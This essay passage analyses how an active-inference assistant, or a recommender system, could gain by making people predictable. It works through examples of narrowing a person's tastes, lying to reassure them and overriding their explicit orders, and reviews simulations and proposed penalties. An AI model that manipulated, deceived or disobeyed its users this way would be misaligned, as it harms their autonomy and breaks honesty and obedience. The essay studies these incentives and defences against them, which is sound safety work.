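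Repeating television evenings improves the score only if the person comes to expect them. As long as the person gives each kind of evening a probability of 25 percent, television scores −1.39 every night. Suppose the person starts as if they had already had one evening of each kind, and adds each new evening to the count. After 56 evenings of television in a row, they expect it with a probability of 95 percent. The first of those evenings scored −1.39, the second −0.92, and the average over all 56 was −0.19. An assistant therefore gains nothing from starting the routine if it plans only one evening ahead, but gains a great deal if it plans a few weeks ahead.

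Even if the designer measured harm against the person's preferences alone, the assistant could gain by changing them. If those preferences put a probability of 0.6 on going out, the least harm an evening can do is 0.51 nats. If the assistant persuades the person to put 0.95 on television, an evening of television does only 0.05 nats of harm. Narrowing the person's tastes therefore lowers harm more than satisfying their existing ones. The same would be true if the assistant narrowed their tastes to evenings out, so it would probably choose whichever taste was easiest to instil and satisfy.

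### The dark-room problem

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Thornton, Friston and Clark, 2012) is a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher about why agents that minimise surprise don't stay in dark, empty rooms. The physicist distinguishes two quantities. H(s) is the entropy of an agent's sensations, which is low in a dark room for anyone. H(s|m) is the average surprise of those sensations under the agent's model m, and according to the theory, agents minimise this second quantity. It is low in a dark room only for an agent whose model predicts darkness, such as an animal that has evolved to live in caves. People expect light, food and company, and their absence in a dark room would be surprising, so people leave.

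In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead that an agent that minimises expected free energy over the long term takes exploratory actions that lead it out of the room.

Sun and Firestone worry in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that appealing to people's expectations explains too much. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger in them, then people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. They compare such explanations to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing.

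The more serious difficulty for alignment is that the physicist's answer takes the model m as given. Thornton and colleagues list three ways to reduce surprise: changing the sensations, changing the predictions, or changing the model itself. They attribute the last to evolution and the development of the nervous system. The physicist's answer explains why people don't seek out dark rooms, but an AI system that spends years with a person could also change that person's model, and could make a dark room unsurprising to them.

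How far an assistant could go in making people predictable depends on which of their expectations can change. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark say in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), a reply to Sun and Firestone, that some predictions about the body's needs are innate and strong. Others gain strength through repeated action, or when people adopt the goals and expectations of parents and peers. An assistant would therefore struggle to make someone content with hunger. It could more easily get them used to watching television, by arranging it every night or by talking about it as a friend would.

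An expectation of variety would probably stop an assistant that plans only a week ahead from making a person more predictable. Someone who never expects more than three similar evenings in a row would find the fourth surprising, so the assistant's plan would start to do harm by its own measure. But the expectation of variety is itself part of m. If experience can weaken it, an assistant with a longer horizon could accept some surprise now in return for a more predictable person later. The theory offers no reason to object to this result. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* notes that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be doing what it expects of itself, just like an agent that leaves them.

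### Deceiving or overruling people for their own good

Da Costa and colleagues concede that a benevolent agent may still deceive people, for example with white lies, because manipulating them may improve their well-being. If well-being is log evidence, many lies would improve it. Suppose a person thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a friend has turned against them, and the assistant learns that it is true. Telling them does 3.00 nats of harm, while reassuring them does 0.05. If the reassurance lowers the person's estimate to 1 percent, finding out later would do 4.61 nats of harm. The lie still scores better unless the chance of discovery is above 64 percent. This calculation leaves out any bad decisions the person makes while deceived, which an assistant with a good model would have to count.

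They also accept that their agent might override explicit orders or act for people's good without their knowledge. Disobedience does harm only to the extent that it surprises the person. Suppose someone with a television routine orders the assistant to bring back varied evenings and is 95 percent sure that it will obey. Disobeying does 2.94 nats more harm than obeying. But once the person is used to the routine, each evening does 1.34 nats less harm than it would in a settled life of varied evenings, so by the third evening the total reduction exceeds the extra harm from disobeying. If the person repeats the order, each refusal will surprise them less.

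There may be good reasons to overrule someone in a case like medical care, but here the agent might do so because it has made the person easy to predict.

### Evidence from recommender systems

These conclusions all follow from the formulas under simple assumptions about how people learn. No known experiment has shown an active-inference agent making people more predictable at their expense. The First Law agent has not been built, so nobody could have tested it. The closest evidence concerns recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see online.

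The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that recommender systems change people to make them predictable. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks does best by changing users' preferences so that they become more predictable, because it can then show them items they are likely to click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a United States Senate forum that recommender systems gradually modify people's preferences and personalities to make them "more predictable consumers of content".

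A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences to make them more predictable. It doubts that existing systems did so, because changing people is hard and any gain in predictability would probably be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changed preferences from new information. Someone who discovers a video channel may predictably click on its next video even though their tastes have not changed.

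It is easier to determine whether a system has an incentive than whether it acts on it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) cites Everitt and colleagues for the point that training a recommender to maximise engagement gives it an incentive to change users' preferences. Causal models can make such claims precise. An analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. If one arrow runs from the system's actions to the user's preferences, and another from those preferences to the system's score, the system may be able to raise its score by changing the preferences. The diagram for a recommender that maximises clicks has both arrows. So does the diagram for the First Law agent, since its actions affect the person's model and the person's model determines how much harm the agent records.

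A diagram of this kind shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that agents able to learn causal structure could help both detect and measure incentives and deception, but they haven't tried it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated the effect in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's taste as an angle on a circle and had users choose items by a Boltzmann rule. Users chose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. Users also drifted towards tastes they expected to be easier to satisfy, following a model from economics. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another to do so over the long term. The long-term recommender moved users far from their original tastes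 and gathered them in one small region.

The table scores the items users chose by three sets of tastes: those they had at the time, those they began with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The figures are average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
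| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement of the three, so a developer who looked only at engagement would have judged it the best. But measured by the users' original tastes, the items it recommended had slightly negative value.

This clearly shows that ordinary training can find such a strategy when one is available. It is little evidence of how often one is available, because Carroll and colleagues designed the environment to contain the incentive and chose a setting in which the recommender would act on it. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

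It is difficult to measure whether a recommender has made people more predictable. When its predictions improve, it may have learned about its users, the users may have changed on their own, or the recommender may have led them to behave more predictably. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* describes this as a basic problem for systems that keep learning from the people they influence. It would also affect an assistant that infers preferences from behaviour. After 56 evenings of television, the person may well choose television, and the assistant's model will fit their behaviour better than it did before.

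### Near-sightedness, fixed preferences, penalties and limits

One proposed remedy is to keep the system from planning far enough ahead to benefit from changing people. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes doing this by dividing training into shorter periods. Carroll and colleagues trace a similar proposal to Krueger and colleagues (2020), and also cite them for the argument that long-term training creates incentives to manipulate users as a side effect. In the evening example, planning only one evening ahead removes the reason to start a routine. But the agent of Da Costa and colleagues is supposed to plan as far ahead as the people it looks after, so making it plan less far ahead would also make it worse at protecting them.

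In the simulation, the near-sighted recommender also pushed users towards one region, though less strongly. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes how this can happen without any planning. An algorithm learns that a user likes one item slightly better than another and recommends it more often, so its later data are increasingly about that item. If the user's tastes follow what they see, the small initial difference can grow.

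Another remedy is to judge outcomes by a fixed record of what the person wanted before the AI system began to influence them. If the record assigns 0.6 to going out, persuading the person to love television gains the assistant nothing, because an evening of television still counts as 0.92 nats of harm. This remedy does not affect ambiguity, so the assistant in the first table would still arrange television. To prevent that, the designer could sharpen the preferences by increasing the difference between the two log preferences. Doubling it would be enough with one signal, but with five signals it would have to be more than six times as large. Sharper preferences would also weaken the assistant's curiosity.

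The larger drawback of a fixed record is that people change for good reasons. Someone who has a child may come to prefer quiet evenings, and an assistant using the old record would keep trying to get them to go out. The record would also preserve any mistake the assistant made in first inferring what the person wanted.

Carroll and colleagues recognise that freezing people's tastes would be undesirable, so they use a penalty instead. Their penalised recommender gives equal weight to the three sets of tastes in the table. In the evening example, suppose the person's tastes would have stayed at 0.6 and 0.4 without the assistant. Persuading them to put 0.95 on television and then providing it does 0.63 nats of harm on average across the three sets, while taking them out does 0.51, so the penalty is enough to stop the assistant from persuading them. But for someone whose tastes began at 0.55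 and 0.45, persuasion does 0.55 nats of harm and going out does 0.60, so the assistant would still persuade them. A penalty with these weights protects strong preferences better than weak ones, which are probably easier to change.

The penalty reduced engagement by 30 percent in the simulation, a loss that a company might not accept. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* also warns that designers may know their system is influencing users and choose not to correct it.

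To apply the penalty, the designer also has to predict how people's tastes would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this using the past choices of 7,500 simulated users. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it was least accurate for the unpenalised one, where accuracy mattered most. For a penalised recommender trained against the learned model, it estimated a total of 15.15 across the three sets of tastes, against a true figure of 15.52. For an unpenalised one, it estimated 7.17, against a true figure of 3.36. An active-inference agent would face the same difficulty, because its own model of the person would supply both the forecast of their tastes and the estimate of the damage.

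Random recommendations are also a less sensible baseline for a personal assistant than for a video feed. People without an assistant are usually still influenced by others, such as friends and advertisers, and some of the resulting changes are unwelcome too. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues for taking account of what people want their preferences to be. A person who wishes they enjoyed going out more would welcome some persuasion towards going out and none towards television. This is a better standard than keeping tastes as they were, but an assistant would have to infer these wishes or ask about them, and it could influence them as well.

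Da Costa and colleagues would limit the agent's powers until it understands people. This is useful because the limits hold even if the agent's score is wrong. An assistant that can suggest an evening but can't book one would find it harder to impose a routine. But an assistant would also shape someone's expectations through its suggestions, so a limit strict enough to prevent this would remove much of the help. Understanding is also a poor reason to lift the limits, because an agent that understands a person better can manipulate them more effectively. It would be safer to decide using evidence from regular periods without the assistant. If the person went back to choosing more evenings out whenever the assistant was off, its developers would have reason to suspect that it had been changing the person instead of learning about them.
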